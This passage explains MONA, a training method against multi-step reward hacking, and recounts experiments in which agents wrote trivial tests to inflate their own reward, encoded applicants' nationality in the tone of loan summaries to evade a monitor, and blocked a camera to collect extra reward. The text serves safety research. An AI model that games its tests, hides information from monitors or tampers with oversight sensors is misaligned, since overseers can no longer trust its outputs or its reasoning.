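An agent judged on each step still has an incentive to cheat if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It learns to take steps that look acceptable and set up a high reward later. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes not passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

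In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step *t* learns to maximise its expected reward from that step to the end of the task at step *T*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{T} r_j\Big]$$

Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

$$r^{I}(h_t,a_t) + r^{A}(h_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward for action *a* after history *h*, and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens.

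Suppose the overseer doesn't know about the €500 limit and gives the same score, 0.6, to splitting the €600 bill and to submitting it as one claim. The later reward averages 0.9 after splitting and 0.5 after a single claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds this to the overseer's score, so splitting wins by 1.5 to 1.1. MONA leaves out the later reward, so both options score 0.6 and the agent has no reason to prefer splitting, even though the overseer didn't notice the trick.

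Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first wrote ten tests for a program, and a model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, often with the same answer every time, which a useless program could pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward and wrote better programs. Both agents were rewarded by the same rules at each step, but under MONA the program's reward didn't influence how the agent learned to write tests.

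The task was somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to act as a bad programmer before training began.

### Hidden messages in a loan summary

Farquhar and colleagues' second test is closer to the problem of misleading reasoning. An agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that a rule based on the applicant's finances gave the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while a rule based on nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

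The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without information about the applicant's nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned about the same applicant's low disposable income. Such changes greatly reduced the agent's reward, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without that information, and changing the nationality made little difference.

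In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The agent still hid the information in the tone of its summary. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. The reward for the final decision was enough to make the summary misleading, even without a penalty on the text, because it also trained the summary. A developer who rewards the final result therefore can't assume that an agent's reasoning will stay readable just because it isn't scored.

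Another version had a fixed copy of the agent make the loan decision from each summary, then scored the summary by the result. The hidden messages reappeared, even though the agent was trained to optimize only one step ahead. Many of the process reward models in the previous section learn from similar rollouts, so they lack MONA's protection no matter how carefully they score each step.

The third test was a simple grid where an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole, so an agent could block the camera and earn reward for both boxes. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, agents had to optimise over more steps to do the task at all, but some settings still produced good work without cheating. A fourth test, with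 two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion the researchers expected.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can, in principle, improve on copying an expert. If the approval for each action exactly equals how well the expert would do from that point on, an agent that always chooses the highest-scoring action does at least as well as the expert, while an agent that copies perfectly can only match the expert. In practice the approval is an estimate, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

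An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that ordinary reinforcement learning could find but the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Similarly, an expense agent might not learn an unusual but legitimate way to file claims faster.

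MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that stores the expected answers to the tests, and in other settings an agent could flatter its overseer in one message. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which again takes up human attention. A model can approve the steps instead, but then the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes one step at a time.

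In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of that time and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. More cases may meet those conditions now, since agents carry out longer tasks and write down less of their reasoning.
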